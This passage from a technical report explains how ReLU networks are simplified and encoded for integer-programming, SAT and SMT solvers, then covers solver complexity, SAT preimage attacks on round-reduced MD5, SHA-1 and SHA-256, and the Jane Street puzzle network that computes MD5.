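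Take the network from the previous section that tests whether two numbers add up to 5. Its inputs are bits, so they lie between 0 and 1. The unit k = ReLU(a₀ + b₀) lies between 0 and 2. The sum inside c = ReLU(a₀ + b₀ − 1) runs from −1 to 1, so c lies between 0 and 1. For s₀ = ReLU(k − 2c), the formula gives L = 0 − 2 = −2 and U = 2 − 0 = 2, and hence a range of 0 to 2. The remaining units follow in the same way:

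| Layer | Unit | Range from the formula | Actual range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | k | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| 1 | c | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 | m | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| 2 | s₀ | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | u₁ | 0 to 3 | 0 to 3 |
| 2 | u₂ | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| 2 | u₃ | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 3 | w | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 |
| 3 | s₁ | 0 to 5 | 0 to 1 |
| 3 | s₂ | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 |
| 4 | e₁ | 0 to 14 | always 0 |
| 4 | e₂ | 0 to 15 | 0 to 1 |
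| 4 | e₃ | 0 to 16 | 0 to 2 |
| Output | y | −30 to 30 | 0 to 1 |

These ranges affect how a constraint solver can represent each unit. In a network of whole numbers, a unit with a range of 0 to 1 can only be 0 or 1, so the solver can treat it as a true/false variable instead of an integer. Units c and u₃ are two examples. A unit with a wider range needs several true/false variables, such as one for each possible value. Under this scheme, the thirteen hidden units need 80 variables with the ranges from the formula, but only 31 with the actual ranges. In the Jane Street puzzle, many units turned out to have a range of 0 to 1, which persuaded the person solving it to switch from integer programming to SAT.

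The formula is loose because it ignores correlations between units. It gives −2 for s₀ by combining the smallest k with the largest c, but c is 1 only when k is 2. The error grows from layer to layer. If two values each have a range of 0 to U, the formula gives their XOR, in the form used here, a range of 0 to 2U. After ten levels of XORs, each combining two results from the level below, the formula would give a range of 0 to 1,024 for a value that is always 0 or 1. Plate and colleagues warn that such bounds can grow exponentially with depth. How badly this affects a hard-coded network depends on how its designer wrote the gates. The OR gate in Bates's library, ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − a − b)), cannot exceed 1 whatever its inputs, so the upper bound returns to at most 1 each time a value passes through one.

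A solver can find tighter bounds by minimising and maximising each unit's sum subject to the arithmetic of all the earlier layers. This requires solving two optimisation problems per unit, and people usually solve simplified versions to save time. Zhong and colleagues show that deciding whether a ReLU ever switches between on and off is NP-hard, so no known method is always fast. For small gates, it is enough to try every input. The unit s₀, for example, depends on only two input bits, so four trials give its exact range.

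### What is left of the small network

The ranges from the formula justify removing only four of the thirteen hidden units. Three of the four, k, m and u₁, have only non-negative inputs, weights and biases, and the other, w, copies s₀.

The actual ranges allow much more. The sums inside s₀, s₁ and s₂ are always 0 or 1, so their ReLUs never cut anything off, and e₁ is always 0. Substituting for these units, the total that layer 4 reads becomes

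4s₂ + 2s₁ + w = 4(u₂ − u₃) + 2(u₁ − 2u₂ + 2u₃) + (k − 2c) = 2u₁ + k − 2c.

Here u₂ and u₃ have cancelled. Since u₁ = m + c, the carry c cancels too, and the total is just 2m + k. With S = 2a₁ + a₀ + 2b₁ + b₀, the whole network is now

y = ReLU(S − 4) − 2·ReLU(S − 5).

The simplified network has two hidden units instead of thirteen and no longer adds column by column. An analyst who saw only this version could not tell that the original network carried digits. The adders in a hash function are unlikely to cancel like this, because later steps need the separate digits.

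The reduced network is equivalent to the original only on the domain used to derive the bounds. If a₁ and b₁ are both 2 and the other inputs are 0, the original outputs 0 and the reduced network outputs −2.

### How much learned networks shrink

Researchers have applied the same reductions to learned networks, usually to save memory or speed up verification. In *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam used an integer-programming solver to search networks that recognise handwritten digits for units that are always on or always off across all possible images, including meaningless noise. They found no such units in networks trained in the ordinary way, so they could remove nothing from them.

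They had more success when training included ℓ₁ regularisation, a penalty on large weights. For networks with two layers of 100 units, a mild penalty let them remove 15 per cent of the units and raised accuracy from 98.00 to 98.14 per cent. A penalty five times as strong let them remove 31 per cent, but accuracy fell to 97.14 per cent. They removed only units that never switched on. Each of these networks took about seven minutes to analyse, despite its small size.

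In *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*, Serra, Kumar and colleagues (2021) sped up the search for units that are always on or always off by looking for counterexamples. Proving that a unit is always on means ruling out every input that would switch it off, but disproving it takes only one such input. They first ran the training images through the network, which ruled out many units that were on for some images and off for others. The solver then searched for inputs that put as many of the remaining units as possible into a state they had not yet shown. Once it proved that no input could do this for any remaining unit, those units were known to be always on or always off.

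On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, this method was typically 183 times faster than the 2020 method and removed up to 56 per cent of a network's connections. On handwritten digits, it removed about 20 per cent of the units and 40 per cent of the connections without hurting accuracy. Networks trained without the penalty still hardly shrank, and the method still could not handle very large ones.

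They also tried using the training images alone, without a proof, to decide which units were safe to remove. The test images showed that roughly 1 per cent of those units were not safe to remove. That is a small error for an image classifier, but in a password check that 1 per cent may include the one unit that matters.

Zhong and colleagues achieved far larger reductions by restricting the inputs. Their networks shrank by a factor of 10.6 on average and 95 at best, and one went from 286,820 ReLU units to about 7,200 in under four seconds. But each reduced network matches the original exactly only on slightly altered versions of a single image. This is enough for their purpose, checking that small changes to an image don't alter the answer, but it would not help find a password that could be anywhere in the input space.

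### Merging two classifiers without looking at a photograph

Learned networks can be simplified much further if training restricts their weights. In one task from WEBench, the benchmark that Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani gave to GPT-6 Astra, two classifiers of cat and dog breeds share an image encoder that turns a photograph into 128 non-negative features. Each classifier has its own head, a layer of 128 ReLU units followed by scores for six to nine breeds. Astra had to write a single smaller head that agreed with both classifiers, without seeing any photographs.

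Astra noticed that about 110 of the 128 units in each head had no negative weights or biases. The features are never negative either, so the ReLUs of those units never change their inputs. In each head, these units together compute one linear map from features to breed scores.

The new head still had to consist of ReLU units, which can't output negative values, but a breed's score can be negative. For K breeds, K + 1 units are enough. One unit can hold a large multiple of the sum of the features, plus a constant. Each of the others holds one breed's score plus this amount, which keeps the total from going negative, and the output layer then subtracts the amount. With six breeds per head, the two linear maps take 14 units. Including the 18 or so leftover units from each head, the total is about 50, down from the original 256.

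All 70 scored merges agreed with each original head on at least 90 per cent of its photographs, the threshold for passing. Ordinary classifiers would not merge like this, but Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani had deliberately trained some of the units with non-negative weights, which was stated in most versions of the task.

In a different merging task, Astra removed ReLUs without checking that their inputs were never negative, and it tested the result only on artificial images it had made. In the two hardest versions, 5 of 20 attempts passed. When Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani restored the removed ReLUs in one of the failed networks, the lost accuracy returned.

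Another WEBench task was to find every removable unit in hard-coded networks with up to 3,072 hidden units. Some units switched on in only about a billionth of the input range, so random testing would have had almost no chance of activating them. Astra used proof instead, and its list was correct in all nine scored attempts.

### Where simplification stops

The four reductions don't produce every equivalent network. Suppose x and y lie between 0 and 1, and a network computes p = ReLU(y − x), q = ReLU(x − y) and r = ReLU(p + q − 1). Bound propagation gives r a range of 0 to 1, but r is always 0 because p and q are never both positive and neither exceeds 1.

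In *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, Zhang and Bölcskei (2026) detect this case by translating the network into a logic whose truth values run from 0 to 1. In that logic, ReLU(x + y − 1) means "x and y". The unit p becomes "y and not x", q becomes "x and not y", and r joins the two with another "and". Rearranging gives "x and not x", which is always false. They also prove that this approach is complete, meaning that if two networks compute the same function on inputs from 0 to 1, then, under mild conditions, a finite series of steps using the logic's axioms turns one network's formula into the other's. The theorem gives no upper bound on the number of steps.

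Lee (2026) proved in *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* that finding the minimum number of hidden units needed to match a given function within a set tolerance is NP-hard, even for networks with a single input. An analyst who has no reductions left to apply usually can't tell whether a much smaller equivalent network exists.

Reductions delete units and add up weights, but they don't identify what the network computes, such as addition or a hash. Even the smallest equivalent network would still need to be interpreted. The Jane Street solver used similar steps to reduce his version of the puzzle from about 2 million nodes to 75,000, and he still didn't know what it computed.

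## Turning the network into constraints for a solver

To use a constraint solver on a network, the analyst must first write each unit's arithmetic in a form the solver accepts. Weighted sums are easy because they are already linear equations. The ReLU is harder because it follows one formula when its sum is positive and another when it is negative. Integer programming, SAT and SMT each handle this differently.

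The network that tests whether two numbers from 0 to 3 add up to 5 is small enough to encode in all three. After the reductions of the previous section it is

y = ReLU(S − 4) − 2·ReLU(S − 5), where S = 2a₁ + a₀ + 2b₁ + b₀.

Suppose an analyst doesn't know what it does and wants every input for which y = 1.

### Integer programming

An integer program allows only linear conditions, so the analyst has to replace each ReLU with a set of inequalities. Take a unit y = max(0, z), and suppose bound propagation has shown that z lies between a negative number L and a positive number U. The encoding adds a switch t, which must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

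- y ≥ z
- y ≥ 0
- y ≤ z − L(1 − t)
- y ≤ U·t

If t = 1, the third inequality becomes y ≤ z. Combined with the first, this gives y = z, so the second requires z ≥ 0. If t = 0, the fourth becomes y ≤ 0, so y must be 0, and the first requires z ≤ 0. The third becomes y ≤ z − L, which always holds because z is never less than L. Together, the four inequalities allow exactly the values that the ReLU allows. A unit whose sum never changes sign needs no switch. The solver in Jane Street's account used this kind of encoding, with one extra whole number per ReLU to record whether its sum was negative.

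In the example, call the two units p and q. Since S runs from 0 to 6, the sum inside p runs from −4 to 2 and the sum inside q from −5 to 1. The whole program is:

| Part | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Inputs | a₁, a₀, b₁, b₀ are each 0 or 1 |
| Unit p | p ≥ S − 4, p ≥ 0, p ≤ S − 4 + 4(1 − t₁), p ≤ 2t₁ |
| Unit q | q ≥ S − 5, q ≥ 0, q ≤ S − 5 + 5(1 − t₂), q ≤ t₂ |
| Switches | t₁ and t₂ are each 0 or 1 |
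| Output | p − 2q = 1 |

A solver might first return a₁ = 1, a₀ = 0, b₁ = 1, b₀ = 1, which is the pair (2, 3). To get a different answer, the analyst adds a condition that at least one bit must change:

(1 − a₁) + a₀ + (1 − b₁) + (1 − b₀) ≥ 1.

The solver now returns (3, 2). The analyst excludes that pair as well, with

(1 − a₁) + (1 − a₀) + (1 − b₁) + b₀ ≥ 1,

and the third run reports that no solution exists.

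This can be checked by hand. Since q is at least 0, p = 1 + 2q is at least 1, so t₁ must be 1 and p = S − 4. If t₂ = 0, then q = 0 and p = 1, so S = 5. If t₂ = 1, then q = S − 5 and the output is 6 − S, which must equal 1, so again S = 5. A total of 5 requires a₁ = b₁ = 1 and a₀ + b₀ = 1. With those values, the two added conditions become a₀ ≥ b₀ and b₀ ≥ a₀, so a₀ and b₀ are equal. Their sum is then 0 or 2, which contradicts a₀ + b₀ = 1.

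A solver usually begins by dropping the whole-number requirement, because linear inequalities are much easier to solve when the variables can be fractions. In the third run, this relaxed problem still has a solution, with a₁ = b₁ = 1 and a₀ = b₀ = ½. The solver then splits the problem on one of the fractional variables, say into a₀ = 0 and a₀ = 1, and solves both relaxed problems. It keeps splitting until each relaxed problem has either a whole-number solution or no solution. At worst, the number of cases doubles with every variable.

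Tight bounds reduce the amount of splitting the solver has to do. When t may be a fraction, the inequalities allow y to be as large as U(z − L)/(U − L). At S = 3, the sum inside p is −1, so p's true output is 0. With the range −4 to 2, the relaxed problem allows outputs up to 2·3/6 = 1. Simple bound propagation on the original fourteen-unit network gives the corresponding sum a range of −4 to 16, which allows outputs up to 16·3/20 = 2.4. The solver needs further splits to rule out such impossible values.

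### SAT

In a SAT problem, every variable is either true or false, and every condition is a clause. A clause is a list of variables or negated variables, at least one of which must be true. For example, the clause ¬x ∨ z ("not x, or z") means that if x is true, z must be true too.

Each logic gate translates into a few clauses. The standard method, due to Tseitin, gives each gate's output its own variable. For an OR gate with inputs x and y and output z, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the clauses ¬x ∨ z, ¬y ∨ z and x ∨ y ∨ ¬z. The first two make z true if either input is true, and the third makes z false if both are false. In the fourteen-unit network, unit c computes a₀ AND b₀, so its clauses are ¬c ∨ a₀, ¬c ∨ b₀ and c ∨ ¬a₀ ∨ ¬b₀.

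Units with more than two possible values need more variables. The unit k = ReLU(a₀ + b₀) can be 0, 1 or 2, so it gets three variables, [k=0], [k=1] and [k=2]. One clause says that at least one of them is true, and three more say that no two are true together. Then there is one clause for each combination of inputs:

- a₀ ∨ b₀ ∨ [k=0]
- a₀ ∨ ¬b₀ ∨ [k=1]
- ¬a₀ ∨ b₀ ∨ [k=1]
- ¬a₀ ∨ ¬b₀ ∨ [k=2]

The ReLU has disappeared. Whoever writes the clauses works out the unit's output for each combination, and the solver sees only the resulting table.

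The size of that table depends on how many values a unit reads and how wide their ranges are. For example, e₃ reads s₂, s₁ and w. With their actual ranges of 0 to 1, it needs 2·2·2 = 8 clauses, but with the looser ranges from bound propagation it needs 3·6·3 = 54. A unit in a learned network may read a hundred values with hundreds of levels each, which would make its table too large for any computer. This encoding therefore suits hard-coded networks, whose gates read a few small numbers, much better than ordinary learned ones.

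If y = 1, the values of most units in the fourteen-unit network can be found by working backwards. The unit e₁ is always 0, so e₃ − 2e₂ = 1, and the units' ranges allow only e₂ = 0 and e₃ = 1. The digits s₂, s₁ and w must then be 1, 0 and 1. The right digit is 1, so k = 1 and c = 0. The other two digits mean that the left column adds up to 2. It receives no carry, so a₁ and b₁ are both 1. This leaves open only which of a₀ and b₀ is 1.

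Most modern SAT solvers use conflict-driven clause learning, which Zaikin (2022) describes in *Inverting Cryptographic Hash Functions via Cube-and-Conquer*. The solver picks a variable and guesses its value. It then looks for clauses in which every entry but one is false, since the remaining entry has to be true. Each value it fills in this way may force others. If every entry in a clause turns out false, the solver works out which guesses caused the conflict and adds a clause that forbids that combination for the rest of the search. It then jumps back to the guess responsible, which may be many guesses earlier.

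Here the solver might try setting a₀ to false. That forces b₀ to be true and gives (2, 3). The analyst excludes this answer with the clause ¬a₁ ∨ a₀ ∨ ¬b₁ ∨ ¬b₀. Setting a₀ to false now leads to a conflict, so the solver derives that a₀ must be true and finds (3, 2). After the analyst excludes that answer too, with ¬a₁ ∨ ¬a₀ ∨ ¬b₁ ∨ b₀, both values of a₀ fail, and the solver reports that the clauses cannot all be true.

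### SMT

An SMT solver accepts the ReLU more or less as a programmer would write it:

```
p = if S - 4 > 0 then S - 4 else 0
q = if S - 5 > 0 then S - 5 else 0
require p - 2*q = 1
```

The solver treats each comparison, such as S − 4 > 0, as a true/false variable. A SAT engine assigns values to these variables, and an arithmetic engine checks whether the resulting equations and inequalities can all be true at once. If they can't, the arithmetic engine returns a set of assignments that conflict, and the SAT engine adds a clause ruling out that combination.

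The two comparisons in the example divide the possible totals into three ranges. If S is at most 4, y is 0, which contradicts y = 1. If S is above 4 and at most 5, y = S − 4, so S = 5. If S is above 5, y = 6 − S, which again gives S = 5, outside this range. The fourth combination of outcomes, with S at most 4 and above 5, is impossible. The remaining problem is to find bits that add up to 5, as before.

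Katz and colleagues built Reluplex, an early solver for ReLU networks, along similar lines in 2017. It extended the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities, and split a ReLU into its on and off cases only when necessary. In 2018 Narodytska and colleagues used SAT for exact verification of binarised networks, whose weights and activations take only two values. Each unit counts how many of its inputs match its weights and compares the count with a threshold. Clauses can express this compactly, without the huge tables, by using extra variables for the running count.

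Whether these solvers can handle a network depends more on its structure than on its number of weights. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used z3, a general-purpose SMT solver, on a model-written network that decides whether a chess king is in check. The network has 194,618 weights, of which only 2,337 are nonzero. They treated each square the king can stand on as a separate problem and proved the network correct for every position in their stated domain in 63 seconds. The integer-programming analysis by Serra and colleagues, described in the previous section, took about seven minutes on learned networks with only two layers of 100 units.

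### What an analyst can ask

Once the network is encoded, the analyst can use the same encoding to answer different questions. The three runs above searched for one input, then a second, then any others. If y = 1 is replaced with y = 2, the conditions have no solution, which proves that the network never outputs 2 on its allowed inputs. The analyst can also use an integer-programming solver to maximise p − 2q, which gives the exact upper bound of 1, whereas bound propagation gave a much looser one.

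To compare two networks, the analyst encodes both with the same input variables and requires their outputs to differ. For whole-number outputs y and y′, this means y − y′ ≥ 1 or y′ − y ≥ 1. The solver can check these cases in two runs, or in one run with an additional binary switch that selects between them. If neither case has a solution, the networks agree on every allowed input.

The solver's answer depends on which input values it is allowed to try. It will find no difference between the fourteen-unit network and its lookup version if the inputs must be bits, but it can find inputs on which the two disagree if fractions are also allowed.

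A solver with a given encoding can also run out of time before it finds a solution or rules one out. The analyst then still doesn't know whether a solution exists. This happened repeatedly with the Jane Street puzzle.

### How hard these problems are in general

A problem belongs to the class NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, where "quickly" means in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. It is NP-complete if it is in NP and every other problem in NP can be quickly translated into it. In 1971 Stephen Cook proved that SAT is NP-complete, the first problem shown to be so. When Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, they proved that it is also NP-complete to decide whether any input to a ReLU network satisfies given linear conditions on the network's inputs and outputs.

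The gates from earlier in this report show why the problem is at least as hard as SAT. For any set of clauses, a designer can build a ReLU network of about the same size that outputs 1 exactly when all the clauses are true, so a method that always decides quickly whether such a network can output 1 would also solve SAT quickly. Allowing fractional inputs doesn't make the problem easier. The expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between, so one extra unit per input can force each input to be 0 or 1. The problem is also in NP because, given the on/off state of every unit as a proposed solution, only linear inequalities remain, and a computer can check these quickly.

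Because SAT is NP-complete, no algorithm solves every case quickly unless P = NP, meaning that every problem in NP can be solved quickly, which is still an open question. NP-completeness doesn't imply that SAT needs exponential time, but many researchers have assumed something close to this, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999. It states that for some constant ε above 0, no algorithm can solve every 3-SAT problem with n variables in about 2^(εn) steps, where 3-SAT is the version of SAT in which each clause has at most three entries.

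The hypothesis is false. OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026, and a day later Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave another, which an internal Claude model found and which was formalised in the proof-checking language Lean. Brunner and colleagues report that the new algorithms take 2^(c·n·log log n/√(log n)) steps, where c is a constant. The factor log log n/√(log n) eventually shrinks towards zero, so the exponent grows more slowly than n. But the factor shrinks so slowly that for n = 2⁶⁴, more variables than any computer could store, it is still 6/8, before multiplying by c.

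Nothing has changed for anyone running a solver, and both papers say their algorithms are not meant to be run. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from OpenAI's parameters that its algorithm tries every assignment on any problem with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, estimated that Anthropic's algorithm would overtake the best earlier ones on general 3-SAT at about 2 to the power of 2.2 trillion variables, which his improvements lowered to 2 to the power of 8.6 billion. He also showed that no algorithm in a class that includes Anthropic's could beat the earlier ones below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 2²⁶⁶).

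In 1990 Stearns and Hunt proposed a weaker conjecture, that SAT on inputs of length L cannot be solved in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps for any constant ε > 0. The new algorithms do not refute it, because their exponent is smaller than n only by a factor that grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of n. Brunner and colleagues argue that this conjecture can replace the refuted one as the basis for most results about which problems are hard, with only slightly weaker conclusions.

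All of these statements concern the worst case, so an analyst can't use them to predict how long a solver will take on a particular network. Solvers routinely handle large industrial problems that have helpful structure, but hash functions are designed to have as little such structure as possible.

### One-way functions and reduced hash functions

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. A proof would also show that P is different from NP, since checking a proposed input only means computing the function once. Without a proof, cryptographers rely on functions that have so far resisted attempts to invert them.

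A cryptographic hash function turns a message of any length into a short number of fixed length, called its hash. It must be preimage resistant, meaning that it is infeasible to find any message with a given hash. MD5, designed in 1992, produces a 128-bit hash. People have been able to produce collisions, pairs of messages with the same MD5 hash, since 2004, and MD5 is now obsolete for security purposes. But collision methods don't find a message for a given hash, and nobody has done that in practice for the full function.

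The core of MD5 takes a 512-bit block, divided into sixteen 32-bit words, and updates four 32-bit registers in 64 steps. Each step combines the registers with one message word and a constant, rotates the result, and adds it to one of the registers. The first sixteen steps use each word once and would be easy to invert on their own, because an attacker can subtract and rotate back to find the word that gives a register any desired value. The last four of these steps are therefore enough to set all four registers to the required values. Later steps reuse the words, starting with step 17, so each word has to work in four different steps over the full 64.

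Researchers invert versions with fewer steps and measure their progress by the number of steps. In 2007, researchers used SAT to invert 39 of the 48 steps of MD4, MD5's predecessor. Zaikin extended this to 43 steps in 2022 on a personal computer. The method requires some registers to equal a fixed constant at certain steps, an idea that Hans Dobbertin published in 1998. These conditions eliminate most solutions, but each 128-bit output has on average 2³⁸⁴ possible 512-bit inputs, so the attacker can give up nearly all of them if the rest are easier to find. Zaikin relaxed one of Dobbertin's conditions and then tightened it gradually to find versions that a solver could finish.

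These conditions don't work on MD5, whose designer had made it more secure. SAT attacks reached 26 steps in 2007 and 28 in 2012, and Zaikin (2023), in *Inverting 29-step MD5 compression function via SAT*, added one more. The most detailed account is by Zaikin (2026), in *Preimage attacks on round-reduced MD5, SHA-1, and SHA-256*, who gives the computing time for three hash functions, with a hash consisting entirely of ones as the target:

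| Function | Steps in full | Steps inverted | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MD5 | 64 | 27 | 4 seconds, 1 core |
| MD5 | 64 | 28 | 32 minutes, 1 core |
| MD5 | 64 | 29 | 4 days 17 hours, 192 cores |
| SHA-1 | 80 | 22 | 40 minutes, 1 core |
| SHA-1 | 80 | 23 | 14 hours 39 minutes, 1 core |
| SHA-1 | 80 | 24 | 3 hours 53 minutes, 192 cores |
| SHA-256 | 64 | 17 | 1 second, 1 core |
| SHA-256 | 64 | 18 | 25 seconds, 1 core |
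| SHA-256 | 64 | 19 | 18 hours 33 minutes, 192 cores |

For MD5, adding step 28 multiplied the computing time by 480, and adding step 29 multiplied it by about another 40,000. Formula size hardly explains the increase. The 29-step problem has 7,392 variables and 95,770 clauses, and the 30-step problem, which Zaikin expects to need new techniques, has only 224 more variables and 3,250 more clauses. Alex, the person who solved the puzzle in Jane Street's account, was left with a formula of a similar order of magnitude when he gave up on SAT.

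To prepare for step 29, Zaikin built 31 problems of increasing difficulty between 28 and 29 steps. He had noticed that a step adds almost no difficulty if it leaves out its message word, so in the last step he used only the first bit of the word for the first problem, the first two bits for the second, and so on up to 31, and set the other bits to zero. He used the easier problems to tune 39 settings of Kissat, a leading SAT solver, which made it about ten times faster on his second set of practice problems.

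He used cube-and-conquer for the final attack. In this method, one solver divides the problem into many smaller ones by fixing the variables whose values simplify the formula most. A second solver, here the tuned Kissat, works on the smaller problems in parallel. With Kissat's default settings, the same attack on 29 steps found nothing in seven days. Seven parallel solvers from the 2024 SAT Competition, and an eighth that had done well on cryptographic problems, also failed on the hardest versions of all three hash functions.

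The 19-step result for SHA-256 involved some luck. Zaikin's direct attempt found nothing in a week, so he solved an easier problem in which 3 of the 32 bits in the last step were set to zero. The input he found also worked for the complete step, which had a 1 in 8 chance.

A better understanding of a function can help far more than a better general-purpose solver. Wain (2026), in *Practical Preimages for 19- and 20-Step SHA-256 with Standard Padding*, inverts 19 steps on a single core in a median of 19.5 seconds, after 18 seconds building a table. The method builds on work by Basra from October 2026 and, like Dobbertin's, gives up most solutions to simplify the rest. SHA-256 contains an operation that takes each bit from y where x has a 1, and from z where x has a 0. If x is all ones, z has no effect. Wain forces two registers in the middle to be all ones, so that one half of the computation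 affects the other much less, and most of what remains can be solved one equation at a time. Zaikin's SAT attack took hundreds of thousands of times more computing time, even though it ignored the fixed bits that the standard adds at the end of a message, which Wain's attack respects.

Even so, Wain's program took about 191 hours on a ten-core computer for 20 steps, and SHA-256 has 64. Theoretical attacks cover more steps, including all 64 steps of MD5 in a 2009 attack, but "attack" here only means a method that needs less computation than trying inputs at random, and these attacks still need far too much to run. Zaikin warns that if the computation needed for the SAT approach keeps rising as sharply as it has over the last few steps, it will exceed that of random guessing before the approach reaches the versions that theoretical attacks cover.

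The Jane Street network contains all 64 steps of MD5. A better encoding could reduce the number of variables, but the solver would still have to invert MD5 unless the analyst knew enough about the input to guess it easily. More generally, if a network checks a condition through a one-way function, searching for inputs cannot feasibly reveal that condition.

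## The Jane Street puzzle: recovering MD5 from 2,721 layers

Jane Street posed its puzzle on a web page with a text box, the network's output for the text entered, and a link to download the network. The box already contained "vegetable dog", for which the output was 0. The page also told a story about finding tensors under a burial mound, and its only advice was to start with the last two layers. The puzzle dates from early 2025. The firm's later account gives the month as February, but the page's code loads the model from a repository named 2025-03-10. The code also lists the solvers in nine entries, two of them for pairs.

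The network has 2,721 linear layers. It takes 55 numbers, the character codes of a text followed by zeros, and returns a single number. The designers wanted to rule out the standard way of searching for an input, which is to calculate how small changes in each input value would affect the output and adjust the values accordingly. The output is 0 for nearly every text and stays 0 under small changes, so these calculations don't show which way to adjust the values. When Jane Street released the puzzle, its designers weren't sure anyone could solve it.

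Their account follows Alex, a university student in his final year, who heard about the puzzle from a roommate. The roommate had given up after two nights.

### Sixteen bytes in the last two layers

Alex began with the last layer, a single unit with 48 inputs. Its weights are sixteen 1s, sixteen −2s and sixteen 1s, and its bias is −15. The 48 units in the previous layer form three groups of sixteen. The groups have identical weights, and their biases differ by 1 from one group to the next.

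He worked out that these two layers contain sixteen copies of the three-part equality test, each comparing a computed byte (a whole number from 0 to 255) with a fixed target. For the first byte, the three biases are −200, −199 and −198, so the target is 199. *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network*, a solution that Nunes posted in May 2026, lists all sixteen targets:

199, 239, 101, 35, 60, 64, 170, 50, 194, 185, 172, 227, 117, 149, 250, 124.

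Each test gives 1 if its byte matches and 0 if it doesn't. With k matching bytes, the last unit's sum is therefore k − 15:

| Matching bytes | Sum | Output after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −15 | 0 |
| 1 | −14 | 0 |
| 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1 | 1 |

Only a full match gives a positive output. Nunes ran the network without the last layer's ReLU, and so got −15 for "vegetable dog" where the puzzle page shows 0. The write-up also says that every wrong input gives −15 or less, but wrong inputs can give anything from −15 to 0. If the sixteen bytes behave like random numbers, about 94 per cent of wrong inputs match no byte, so it isn't surprising that all four wrong texts in the write-up gave exactly −15.

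Alex now knew that the network turns a text into a 16-byte number and compares it with a second number, which he could read. He didn't yet know how the other 2,719 layers compute the first number.

### Solvers that never finished

He spent hours tracing dependencies through smaller parts of the network but couldn't find a part he understood. He then tried to find a solution without understanding the network, by converting all of it into an integer program and running a solver to search for an input that would produce the target. The solver kept running without finishing, so he learned nothing from the attempt.

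Next he sorted the units by their incoming weights and found only a few kinds, one of which passed on a value from two layers back. He also found circuits that recurred across many layers. Reductions like those described earlier cut the problem from about 2 million nodes to 75,000, but the integer program still didn't finish.

After bound propagation narrowed the ranges of many nodes, Alex switched to a SAT solver. The SAT version had 200,000 variables, one for each value that each node could take. If all 75,000 nodes remained, that was an average of fewer than three values per node. After a day, the solver had reduced the problem to 20,000 variables, but it made no further progress.

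In hindsight, 20,000 variables is about what one would expect for MD5. Zaikin's encoding, which he wrote directly from the algorithm, would take about 15,000 for all 64 steps if each step after the 30th added as many as the 30th did. The reductions had probably removed most of what the neural network added to the hash function. Alex had no way of knowing this, because he still couldn't say what the core computed. He could neither shrink it further nor solve it.

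### From a repeating pattern to a hash function

After many days he started thinking about the designer instead of the network. Somebody had built the puzzle for people to solve. He reasoned that a SAT solver could probably have found an answer if the weights were random, so the core was more likely a function chosen because search can't reverse it. He asked ChatGPT for common hash functions and compared them with a plot of the layer widths, which repeated exactly in 32 periods of 48 layers. When he asked which common hash functions use 32 blocks of computation, ChatGPT answered that nearly all of them do.

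To find out which hash function it was, he entered texts into the network and compared the values in the second-to-last layer with several common hashes of the same texts, which he computed with ordinary programs. Only MD5 matched.

This comparison is much better evidence than the pattern of widths. An unrelated function would match all sixteen bytes of a given text's MD5 hash about once in 2¹²⁸ tries, so after one full match, the network almost certainly computes MD5 for that text. A few more matches make it likely that it also does so for similar texts. They are weaker evidence for texts of a different kind, such as much longer ones. Jane Street notes that Alex had no proof that the network always produces an MD5 hash.

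### The steps of MD5

*The MD5 Message-Digest Algorithm* (Rivest, 1992) defines MD5, which works on blocks of 64 bytes. The text comes first, followed by a byte with the value 128, then zeros until 56 bytes are full. The last eight bytes hold the length of the text in bits, lowest byte first. "Vegetable dog" has 13 characters, or 104 bits, so its length bytes are 104 followed by seven zeros.

The padding takes at least one byte and the length takes eight, so the longest text that fits into one block has 55 characters. The network has exactly 55 inputs. Its designers implemented MD5 for a single block, and an analyst who knew the format could have taken the number of inputs as a clue. The 16-byte target is another clue, since the newer hash functions SHA-1 and SHA-256 produce 20 and 32 bytes.

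The block's sixteen words, X[0] to X[15], hold four characters each. The four registers, a, b, c and d, start at fixed values, and each of the 64 steps replaces one of them according to the formula

new a = b + ((a + f(b, c, d) + X[k] + T[i]) rotated left by s places),

where every addition wraps around at 2³². The constant T[i] is different at each step. It is the whole-number part of 2³² · |sin i|, with i in radians, so T[1] is 3,614,090,360. After each step the registers change roles, so that all four take their turn as a. The function f works on each bit position separately and changes every sixteen steps, as do the order of the message words and the amounts of rotation:

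| Steps | f(b, c, d) in each bit position | Rotations | Step that uses X[14] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | c where b is 1, otherwise d | 7, 12, 17, 22 | 15 |
| 17–32 | b where d is 1, otherwise c | 5, 9, 14, 20 | 26 |
| 33–48 | b XOR c XOR d | 4, 11, 16, 23 | 36 |
| 49–64 | c XOR (b OR NOT d) | 6, 10, 15, 21 | 51 |

After the last step, MD5 adds the starting values to the registers and outputs the sixteen bytes. The word X[14] holds the lower half of the length.

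In a ReLU network, f needs only a few logic gates per bit, and a rotation needs none because the designer just connects the wires in a different order. The additions take the most logic because they need the parallel carry adder described earlier.

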